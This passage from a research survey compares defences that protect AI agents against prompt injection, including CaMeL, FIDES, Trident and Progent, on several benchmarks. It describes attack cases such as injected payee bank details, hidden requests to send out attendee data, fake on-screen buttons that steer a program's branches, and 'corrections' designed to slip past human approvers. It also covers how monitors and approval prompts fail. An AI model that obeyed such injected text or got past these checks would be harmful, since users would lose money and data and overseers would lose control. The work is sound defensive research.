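In the largest group, the planner had written a program that reached a call containing nothing from the attacker, but the policy blocked the call because it depended on untrusted data. Nobody knows how many of these programs would have finished correctly if the policy had let them continue.

In the equipment purchase, for example, a planner could write every step in advance: extract two prices and two delivery dates, compare them, look up the account and pay. But the price and the choice of supplier would still come from files that outsiders wrote, so a strict policy could block the payment. Better foresight by the planner wouldn't help with tasks like this one. In the 18 tasks where the content decides what to do, the planner would also have to foresee the jobs themselves.

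### Tasks that contain instructions worth following

Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn to address a different weakness of earlier benchmarks, which rarely include outside instructions that the agent should follow. Such instructions are common on real websites. At checkout, a customer might see an instruction to log in first, and logging in might require a code sent by email. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside text can't complete the purchase.

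AgentDyn has 60 tasks, divided equally among shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. With 28 attacker goals, these make 560 pairs. Every task requires the agent to plan as it goes and has at least one helpful instruction that it can't avoid. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications instead of one or two.

Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 60% and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models. No attacks succeeded against it either, but this is weak evidence of security because it finished no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the result to CaMeL's static program, which cannot incorporate a step that the agent discovers only during the run. CaMeL scored slightly above zero on ReplanInject, perhaps because the conditions and choices there leave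 it some tasks that it can plan for.

Systems that don't follow a fixed program had trouble too. Before the agent starts, a defence called Tool Filter removes the tools that the task doesn't seem to need. With GPT-4o it completed 8.3% of the tasks, because it had often removed a tool that became necessary later. ProtectAI's detector reduced GPT-4o's score to zero by treating helpful instructions as attacks. Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, more suitable for real use. It completed 55% of the tasks, but 9% of the attacks succeeded. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, did better on both measures with Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 58.3% and 3.8%, but with GPT-4o it let 27.6% of the attacks through.

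Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since many would otherwise stop and wait. The instruction makes the scores comparable but excludes designs in which a person decides doubtful cases.

### Why the scores for one design differ so much

Two other studies from 2026 ran CaMeL on AgentDojo or on tasks derived from it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen of them are small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the largest has 35 billion. Chang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, on altered versions of the 40 workspace tasks. Together with the results above and an earlier one, the figures for CaMeL range from about half of the tasks to none:

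| Study | Tasks | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% (strict version) |
| Xu and colleagues | AgentDojo | 15 open-weight models, average | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 40 altered workspace cases, under attack | GPT-5.6-Luna | 100% on the original cases | 27.5% |
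| *Trident* | ReplanInject | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 8.9% |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |

The choice of tasks best explains the last two rows, but it can't explain the result from Chang and colleagues. Only 2 of the 40 original workspace tasks are data-dependent, and the model is newer than the others in the table. Their altered attacks try to change the content of an action the user requested, such as the amount in an invoice summary, so some of CaMeL's failures may come from attacks that interfered with the answer. The procedure that generated the cases could also change the user's request. The tasks remained feasible, though, since a defence that uses a model to find and delete injected text kept utility at 90% on the same cases. One of the 40 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and three succeeded against that defence.

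Policies account for another part of the spread. The strict version that Choi and colleagues ran also tracks how untrusted data influences conditions, so it blocks more calls. The handling of refusals matters too. A denial ended CaMeL's run in *Trident*'s tests, whereas FIDES reports the monitor's refusal to the planner, which can then try something else.

The published results for FIDES are hard to reconcile. Costa and colleagues reported that it completed 50% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o and policy checks, while *Trident* measured 25.8% with GPT-4.1, a later model. *Trident* used the same type of policy but a different implementation, built on Microsoft's agent framework. Costa and colleagues had also tuned their GPT-4o instructions by hand on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, so the two results probably come from somewhat different systems.

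Small models are a further problem because CaMeL needs a planner that can write programs in its restricted version of Python. For 8 of the 15 models Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of runs ended without a program the interpreter could execute. With IBM's Granite-4.2-8B the share was 68%, because the model often returned no code. Under attack, CaMeL completed 7.3% of tasks with Granite, compared with 56% for the undefended agent.

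Size helped within Google's Gemma 4 family. The share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% with the smallest model to 3.3% with the 12-billion-parameter one, and CaMeL's utility under attack rose from 22.2% to 55.5%. Across all 15 models, however, Xu and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's general ability and how often its programs failed.

Those failures persisted even though CaMeL's planner could try to repair a faulty program up to ten times. Allowing fewer attempts would presumably lower the score, but extra attempts use more tokens. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per run, more than three times the undefended agent's 28,000.

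Tool documentation probably matters too, since a planner that can't read a tool's output has to rely on a description of it. Most of AgentDojo's tools return simply formatted plain text, while AgentDyn's webpages arrive as HTML, with advertisements and other material around the part the agent needs. The benchmarks differ in so many other ways that their scores don't show how much of the loss comes from this difference.

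### Fixing only the actions that change something

In CapLite, which Xu and colleagues built for small models, the planner lists the calls that will change something, such as sending a message or making a payment, and doesn't have to write a program. It works from the user's request alone and leaves blanks for values it doesn't know. A second component may then look things up with read-only tools, in whatever order seems useful. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model picks one for each blank or writes free text such as the body of a message. Code then permits a call only if every argument that decides whom or what the call affects appears in the user's request.

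In tests on AgentDojo, none of 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded. When there were no attacks, CapLite completed 28.1% of the tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. It would ask the user to confirm Bob's address before sending him his document, because the user never stated the address. Xu and colleagues counted such requests as failures because nobody was there to answer them.

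Such questions caused only 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. In 43% of failures, the planner left out a required action. In another 38%, the agent made every planned change, or answered a question that required no changes, and still got the task wrong. For small models, then, poor planning and execution caused most of the loss, and the rule about arguments caused comparatively little.

Xu and colleagues also let the planner add actions after reading the data. Average utility without attacks across eight models rose from 25.6% to 27.7%, but 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, up from none. The gain is small partly because few of AgentDojo's tasks need a new plan. Code still checked every argument, but an attacker could add an action whose recipient or amount the user had mentioned for another purpose.

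## Letting content influence the plan through short answers and human approval

A planner needs some information from Jane's email to do the jobs listed in it, but if it reads the email itself, anyone who wrote part of the email can steer it. Some systems instead give the planner a few facts about the text, as answers too short to hold an instruction. They also ask the user about calls that the policy doesn't cover. How well this works depends on how much the answers reveal and how carefully people respond to the requests.

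### What a yes-or-no answer can carry

An answer with n possible values carries log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three. A planner that receives only a "yes" or "no" about an email can proceed in at most two ways, whatever an attacker writes in the email.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues use this by adding a type to each label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no value to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no value, but not untrusted free text, influence a consequential action.

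This makes the meeting-request task possible:

1. The planner fetches the latest three emails and receives a handle.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only a yes-or-no answer.
3. It opens that answer and learns "yes".
4. It asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which stay behind another handle.
5. It creates the calendar event with that handle.

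An attacker can cause a false calendar event or hide a real request. But the planner receives only the answer that there is a meeting to schedule, so the email can't make it forward the mailbox. If the planner asked which job an email calls for, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message, the attacker could choose any of them.

Costa and colleagues think a single yes-or-no value is unlikely to deliver an injection, which seems right, but a series of answers can carry much more information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, and 60 are enough to spell out an 18-digit account number. An attack would need the planner to ask suitable questions, but earlier answers affect what it asks next. FIDES labels each answer with its capacity but, as *Trident* points out, doesn't total the capacity across answers. Costa and colleagues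 left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their scores don't show how well constrained answers work.

### Trident's three models

Trident does keep a total, and it adds a third model to the usual two:

- The planner sees the user's request, the tool descriptions, handles and short answers, but no untrusted text.
- The quarantined model fills in forms about the untrusted text and starts afresh with every form.
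- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool descriptions and the administrator's standing policy. It finishes before the agent reads any outside data.

A reference monitor checks every output of all three. The policy model never receives the planner's requests, because they may depend on answers that an attacker influenced. If it did receive them, the attacker could influence the rules too.

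*Trident* illustrates the design with a caterer's invoice. Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded the caterer's email about a team event. The user asks the agent to do what the email asks, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email. One gives new bank details for the caterer, and the other asks the recipient to send a list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

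The planner receives the email as a handle and sends the quarantined model a form:

| Question | What the planner sees | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email contain an invoice? | Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of the three vendors on file sent it? | One of three names | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 |
| What is the amount? | A handle | 0 |
| What would be a suitable reply? | A handle | 0 |

The monitor subtracts these 2.58 bits, whatever the answers are, from an influence budget, β, which the administrator set beforehand. A second budget, σ, covers feedback about whether a query or a tool call succeeded. An attacker may be able to make a call fail, and the planner may change its plan in response, so each report of success or failure uses one bit unless the planner could already have worked out the result. Reporting on the form and on the payment uses two bits, which brings the total to 4.58.

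The monitor rejects any form that would show the planner an account number, an email address or a passage of text. The attacker can still hide the invoice, name another vendor on file or change the sealed amount, but can't show the planner the new bank details.

### Rules with blanks, and calls that are harmless one by one

Nobody can write a rule that names the payee at the start of the task, because the payee's name is in the email, so Trident's administrator writes a template, which is a rule with a blank for the missing value. The payment template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, provided that θ comes from the record of a vendor on file. The policy model picks the templates a task needs. It may tighten them, such as by lowering the cap if the user named a limit, but it can't loosen them or write new ones.

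When the planner looks up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor fills in θ from the record. A payment to the account in the email violates the administrator's policy, so the monitor blocks it without human review. It also blocks sending the attendee list, because the outside address belongs neither to Jane nor to the vendor's contact on file. The amount must come from the email, since no trusted record contains it, so an attacker could inflate the bill up to the cap, but the money would still go to a vendor on file.

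Limiting the agent to a single payment matters because a monitor that checks each call separately can approve a harmful series of calls. Ten payments of $5,000 each stay within a $5,000 cap but total $50,000. Trident's policies therefore keep a record of the task so far. They can restrict the number and order of calls and compare a call with values from earlier ones. In the example, the agent may reply to Jane only after reading her email, and only at the address that sent it. If the caterer also asks for a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds the limit for the task, so the monitor asks the user.

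*Trident* reports that neither CaMeL nor FIDES has policies of this kind. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend FIDES to check the whole history of calls. In any of these systems, though, someone has to anticipate which series of calls would be harmful. For example, a limit on payments would not stop an agent from sharing 200 files one at a time.

### What the theorem bounds

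*Trident* proves a limit on how far untrusted text can steer the planner. Hold fixed the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's answers to approval requests. Then all possible attackers together can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different observable traces. A trace is the record of what the planner proposed, what the monitor replied and which calls ran. It leaves out the contents of handles, so two runs that send different sealed messages can have the same trace.

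The proof treats the possible runs as a tree that branches whenever the monitor discloses something. If a disclosure has d possible values, the monitor must charge c ≥ log₂ d bits for it, so d ≤ 2^c. Suppose r bits remain before the charge. Each branch then has r − c bits left, and if each has at most 2^(r−c) endings, all of them together have at most

d · 2^(r−c) ≤ 2^c · 2^(r−c) = 2^r

endings. Working back from the ends of the tree gives 2^(β+σ) at the start. With both budgets at zero, there is only one possible trace, and nothing an attacker writes can change it.

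For the caterer's invoice, budgets of β = 3 and σ = 2 give a bound of 32 traces, but only 10 are possible. If the form fails, there is one trace. If the email contains no invoice, there are three, because the form still names one of three vendors. If the email contains an invoice, there are six, because the payment to any of the three vendors may succeed or fail.

The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also proved that every call the agent executes, including any the user approved, passes the administrator's policy. Both results hold whatever the models output.

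Real tasks use many more bits than the example. On ReplanInject, the benchmark where content usually decides part of the plan, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. A budget of 19 bits permits 524,288 traces and one of 26 bits permits about 67 million, before counting feedback. The bound also doesn't measure how harmful a trace is. *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits one. Because each budget applies to one task, someone who can write to the user every day gets a new budget every day.

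Still, 26 bits would hold only about three characters of ordinary text. An undefended agent's planner typically read 376 to 400 of the 428 characters in an injection. An attacker facing Trident can choose among a great many plans, but only those the planner would write in response to ordinary-looking answers. This gives the attacker much less control than dictating a plan would.

Some of the influence Trident counts is also of little use to an attacker. In one run of the equipment purchase, where an attacker had planted a false account number in a supplier's offer, Trident used 10.8 bits of influence. The planner used 2 bits to learn whether each supplier could meet the deadline, 2.8 to identify a past payment to the chosen supplier, and 6 to learn how many records the payment tool had returned. Trident paid the right account in all three of its runs on this task.

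The budgets contributed nothing to Trident's results because the researchers set them too high to stop any run. *Trident* instead credits the sealed handles, the policies and the user's review. To estimate the effect of lower budgets, the researchers replayed the recorded runs in which the user granted every request, and counted any run that exceeded a lower cap as a failure. With GPT-4.1, a cap of 32 bits on each budget lowered the attack success rate from 4.1% to 3.1% and utility under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. With three other models, the same cap lowered the attack success rate to between 0.5% and 1.8% and utility by 8 to 15 points. These are rough estimates, since a planner that saw its budget running out might have asked fewer questions.

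*Trident* suggests that administrators use runs without attacks to set budgets that 95% of successful runs stay under. On ReplanInject, this gave budgets of 39 to 88 bits of influence. At 88 bits, the number of permitted traces has 27 digits, so the theorem guarantees very little. A budget that size may still be useful for flagging unusual runs. In the replay, it reduced attacks by up to 1.4 percentage points and lowered utility by 1 to 5 points.

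### How much Trident completes

The researchers ran Trident with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Depending on the model, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed under 10%. When the user approved every request, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded.

These averages combine tasks with very different completion rates. Trident completed every run of the two tasks whose plan doesn't depend on the content. On the 40 tasks whose plan partly depends on it, Trident completed 52.8% to 72.7% of attacked runs. Most of the failures came from 18 of these 40, where the content determines which actions to take and how many, and Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs.

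Those open-ended tasks were also the most vulnerable. When the user granted everything, 175 attacks succeeded across the four models, 148 of them on tasks where the content determines which actions to take. On the three "do what this email says" tasks, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded.

Attacks explain little of the lost utility, since Trident completed only slightly more of the partly open tasks without them. The researchers read 48 randomly chosen failures from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 27, the planner had picked the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident keeps sealed. Since most of these failures were mistakes by the models, Trident's scores may well rise with better models. CaMeL's failures on the same benchmark were mostly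 policy refusals, which a better model wouldn't remove.

A run on ReplanInject cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an agent without a defence, and took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Administrators also have to write the standing policy by hand. When the researchers replaced their own policy with a generic one that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change, GPT-4.1 still completed 52.5% of attacked runs. The attack success rate, measured with every request granted, rose to 5.8%.

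### Policies that change as the agent reads

Trident's policy model never receives outside data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a model revise the policy after reading what the tools return. Code then limits what the revision can do.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes allowing it to read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. Once the agent finds the right Slack account, the model proposes restricting messages to that account. But one of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose allowing that too.

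Before a new policy takes effect, a solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together) compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. In the example, Progent restricts the Slack messages to one account without approval, but it needs approval to add the Slack tools and again to add outgoing email. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policy.

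On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without lowering utility, even though Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. When a careful reviewer refused unrestricted access to sensitive tools, no attack succeeded.

Few AgentDojo tasks depend on data, so the agent seldom has a good reason to widen its policy, but on ReplanInject it often does. *Trident* tested Progent there with GPT-4.1, again granting every expansion, and 33.1% of attacks succeeded. Legitimate and malicious reasons for new permissions arrive in the same text, and the solver can detect an expansion but can't determine whether the user would want it.

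### Approval as a second way in

FIDES can also request human approval when a call breaks its policy. On attacked ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, allowing these requests raised the share of tasks it completed from 5.1% to 36.6%.

*Trident* measures attacks on each system in two ways. One grants every request. The other assumes a careful user, who rejects any request that names the target of the attacker's call, such as the attacker's account. These are the results with GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject under attack:

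| System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed, every request granted | Attacks that succeed, careful user | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | | |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | 2.09 |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0% | 1.19 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0% | 0.91 |

Even with the careful user, 11.9% of attacks on Progent succeeded. Progent asks the user to approve a rule, and a rule such as "allow payments" can permit the attacker's call without naming the attacker's account. The reviewer in Shi and colleagues' own tests would have refused such a broad rule, so the figure partly reflects how *Trident* defines a careful user.

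With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked runs, compared with 64.4% for Trident. Its lead came from the 18 tasks where content decides the actions, and on those it asked the user about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, the two systems performed almost equally. FIDES gives up most of its guarantee to get this lead. Its planner read free text from untrusted sources in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and after that the user's judgement was the only check left. If the user approves every request, 6.0% of attacks on FIDES succeed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.4% for Trident, where an approved call must still pass the administrator's policy.

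Trident's approval requests show the exact call with all its arguments and mark which arguments come from untrusted sources. Each approval allows that call to run once. Depending on the model, only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests in attacked runs showed the attacker's call, so most were for something the user wanted. The researchers also tried to overwhelm the user with requests by splitting the attacker's action into eight parts, but the requests did not become more frequent.

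The most effective attack tested presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested. The user then sees an approval request they expected, with one wrong detail. If the user approves everything, this attack succeeds in 10% of runs. The careful user blocks it every time, but that user is simulated by a scoring rule, and a real person might easily miss a wrong account number.

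### How people respond to requests

Most of the evidence about real users comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

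A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check. The gap between 13.6% and the careful user's 100% is still too large to ignore. If people reviewed Trident's requests no better than the testers did, about 3.5% of attacks would succeed with GPT-4.1, instead of none. The attack success rate with every request granted is therefore a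 more realistic guide for these systems.

People also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

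Experience seems to change the way people supervise agents more than the amount they supervise them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Asking less often

One way to reduce habitual approval is to ask people only when it matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that labels and policies make this possible, and that this benefit has been overlooked. Commercial agents commonly ask before every consequential action. Researchers usually compare a restricted agent that can't ask for approval with an unrestricted agent that doesn't need it, which makes the restrictions look like a bigger drawback than they are.

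The paper therefore counts how many tasks each agent completes without asking for approval. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the paper's own system, completed 59.1%. Prudentia is built on FIDES but tells the planner what the policies are so it can avoid breaking them. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia made about half as many requests as FIDES while completing nearly as many tasks.

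This benefit applies only to people who would otherwise review every action, and only to injections. A payment that satisfies the policy can still be a mistake by the model, and a user who is no longer asked to approve it has no chance to notice.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls. But a mistake in that one decision can do more harm than a mistake in approving a single call. If the user overlooks an injected line in the email, the planner treats that line as trusted text and may act on it without asking again.

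Some evidence suggests that people handle large, infrequent decisions better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. But asking less often can't solve the whole problem, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The information in a request probably matters too. A payment request that marks the account number as untrusted should be easier to judge than a shell command.

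Anthropic has a model do the reviewing. This automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user.

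Like other guard models, such a check can't replace a reference monitor. But it could give approvals in place of the user in a system like Trident, where the administrator's policy limits the damage from a wrong approval by either one. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tools' outputs, so that injected text can't reach it directly. Without those outputs, it also can't determine whether the agent found a value in one of them or made it up. Trident's monitor records where values come from and could supply that information.

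Some questions still need a person to answer them. For example, the user may have to call Jane to ask which of two instructions in her email is really hers.

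## Computer screens, code repositories and teams of agents

Policies and approval requests only work if code or a user can tell from a proposal what it would do. An email proposal names its recipient, so code can compare the name with a list and a user can read it. Many agents don't have tools like that. Some operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, while others type commands into a shell or pass work to other agents in ordinary language. Their proposals leave out much of what a reference monitor needs.

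### Why a policy can't judge a click

A call to `send_email(to, subject, body)` means the same thing wherever it occurs, but a call to `click(640, 412)` doesn't. As Foerster and colleagues point out, the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what the screen shows there. A monitor can check that the coordinates lie on the screen, but it can't determine the click's effect from the coordinates alone.

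Labels don't solve the problem, because the agent finds a button by looking at a screen that may contain strangers' text. Nearly every pair of coordinates would be untrusted, and a policy that required trusted coordinates would block nearly every click. The monitor could use a model to determine what the button does, but its decision would then depend on the model's interpretation of a page that an attacker may have partly written. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their tests for this reason.

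In a browser, the monitor can check requests to servers instead of individual clicks. Clicking "Buy", for example, sends the shop's server a request that identifies the operation. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a sandbox that intercepts these requests and applies the policy to them, whatever clicks or keystrokes produced them. Foerster and colleagues think this would be hard to extend to desktop programs, where a click can change a file or a system setting without sending any request.

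### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a screen normally look at a new screenshot before each action, which CaMeL doesn't allow its planner to do. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless built a version for screens, CaMeL-NOVA, in which the planner writes the whole program from the user's request. The program repeats three steps:

1. To observe, it asks the quarantined model, which can see the screen, for a description or a list of what is there.
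2. To verify, it has a quarantined model compare that description with a guess the planner wrote in advance, such as "a website is open in the browser". The interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
3. To act, it asks the quarantined model where a particular button or field is, and the interpreter clicks or types there. The program then checks whether the screen changed.

One test task was to browse a natural products database, and it didn't specify what would be on the screen at the start. The planner, OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote a program that first checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty search page or the desktop. If it shows the desktop, the program looks for a browser icon, and if that fails, it opens the system's launcher and types the browser's name.

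Writing out alternatives like these makes the programs much longer than the ones CaMeL needs for AgentDojo:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, generic instructions | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA program are fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they make a large difference. On 60 tasks with three tries each, the planner completed 11 with generic instructions and 35 with the observe-verify-act method. Foerster and colleagues developed the method by studying programs that had succeeded on the OSWorld benchmark, then tested it on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

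### What the 57% counts

OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. They tested it on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in a single undefended run. With Claude as the quarantined model, CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five tries, and 31 (28%) when given only one try.

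| Tasks | Quarantined model | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 that Claude completed undefended | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| 76 that OpenCUA completed undefended | OpenCUA-32B | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| 60 that UI-TARS completed undefended | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| All 339 that OSWorld can score | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 22.7% | |

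Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the five-try figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful try. On a real computer, a failed try may also change files or submit a form before the next one starts.

The split probably retains more of the agent's performance than the 28% figure suggests. Foerster and colleagues chose tasks that Claude had just completed, so the undefended agent scores 100% by construction, although it might fail some in a second run. This selection also leaves out any task that CaMeL-NOVA could complete but Claude couldn't.

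The last row of the table avoids this problem because it covers all 339 tasks that OSWorld can score. Without the defense, UI-TARS completed 60 in one try, or 17.7%. CaMeL-NOVA completed 51, or 15.0%, which is 85% as many. But UI-TARS is a small open-weight model, and CaMeL-NOVA added GPT-5 as its planner. The stronger planner may have made up for much of the performance lost to the split. A cleaner test would also run GPT-5 as an undefended agent, which the study didn't include.

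The undefended baselines also need careful reading. OSWorld can't score 30 of its 369 tasks automatically and counts them as successes by default. Foerster and colleagues report an undefended score of 37.7% for Claude, which includes these 30 tasks. Without them, the score is 32.2%. They also limited Claude to 15 steps to save time and money, while its published score of 58.1% was measured with a limit of 50.

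The 30 automatic successes don't affect the 57%, but they do affect another of the study's headline results, that CaMeL-NOVA improves small models by up to 19%. That figure compares 29.0% for CaMeL-NOVA with 24.4% for UI-TARS alone, and both scores include the 30 tasks. CaMeL-NOVA also had three tries at each task, while UI-TARS had one. With one try each and the automatic successes removed, CaMeL-NOVA scores slightly lower than UI-TARS alone.

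Changing the planner affected the results far more than changing the quarantined model. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, CaMeL-NOVA completed 39, 40 or 41 within five tries, depending on which of the three quarantined models processed the screen. In a smaller test of 17 tasks, GPT-5 as planner completed 12 and xAI's Grok-4 completed 10, while seven other planners completed between 4 and 6. The weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for navigating a complicated program.

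### The price of planning at every step

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time. They had to let the planner read yes-or-no answers about the screen, since otherwise it could not react to anything. To limit how much it could learn this way, they capped the number of calls and how often it could reuse any one variable.

Planning at every step didn't help much. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the FIDES version completed 20 in one try and 40 within five, compared with 25 and 39 for CaMeL-NOVA. The FIDES version also used many more tokens, so running a set of 17 tasks with five tries cost $76.07, compared with $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA.

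Most of CaMeL-NOVA's cost comes from writing the long programs. The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40, although it never processed a screenshot.

### When the screen gives a false answer

The planner in CaMeL-NOVA never receives text from the screen, so an attacker can't make it write a new step. But which branch the program takes depends on the quarantined model's output, and an attacker who controls part of the screen can influence that output. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, the page may contain a fake version of a button that the program looks for, so the interpreter clicks it and opens the attacker's website.

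They tested two extra checks. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other added a second model from a different company. Against attacks that used imitations, the first check raised an alarm in 6 of 10 runs and the combined checks in 5 of 10, though each faced a different version of the attack. The first check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the combined checks on 3. A different kind of attack evaded both checks even at their strictest setting.

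How much harm an attacker can do depends on the program. One false answer can send the agent to the wrong site or make the task fail. An attacker can divert a payment only if the program already includes one and the user is logged in, and doing so takes at least two false answers that are consistent with each other.

Control-flow integrity guarantees less for clicks than for emails, because an email tool always sends an email, while the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, observe that a planned click can land on an unintended target without any change to the program. The guarantee still holds in that case, because the interpreter makes the click the planner asked for, but an attacker who controls what is under the pointer can give that click an effect the planner never intended.

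### Replacing clicks with named actions

Piet and colleagues propose giving agents a set of functions for each website, such as "search products" or "add to cart", so that a planner can use actions whose meaning is known in advance. To estimate how widely this approach could apply, they sorted the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

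Piet and colleagues judged that 81% of the tasks need only a fixed program, with no model involved while it runs. The other 19% also need a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to decide which reviews are negative. None of the tasks needs a new plan along the way. They made these judgements by hand, without running an agent, and assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy set of functions. Real sites fall well short of that. The forum's own programming interface, for example, supports only a third of its tasks.

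In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the missing functions for four of the sites. Where a site had no suitable programming interface, they wrote a fixed script that operates the page. They documented each function's inputs, outputs, side effects and possible errors. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program using these functions and tests it on made-up responses before running it on the live site. If the program fails on the live site, the planner receives a restricted error message, such as a notice that a quantity is missing, and can revise the program up to three times. The message must not include any text from the website.

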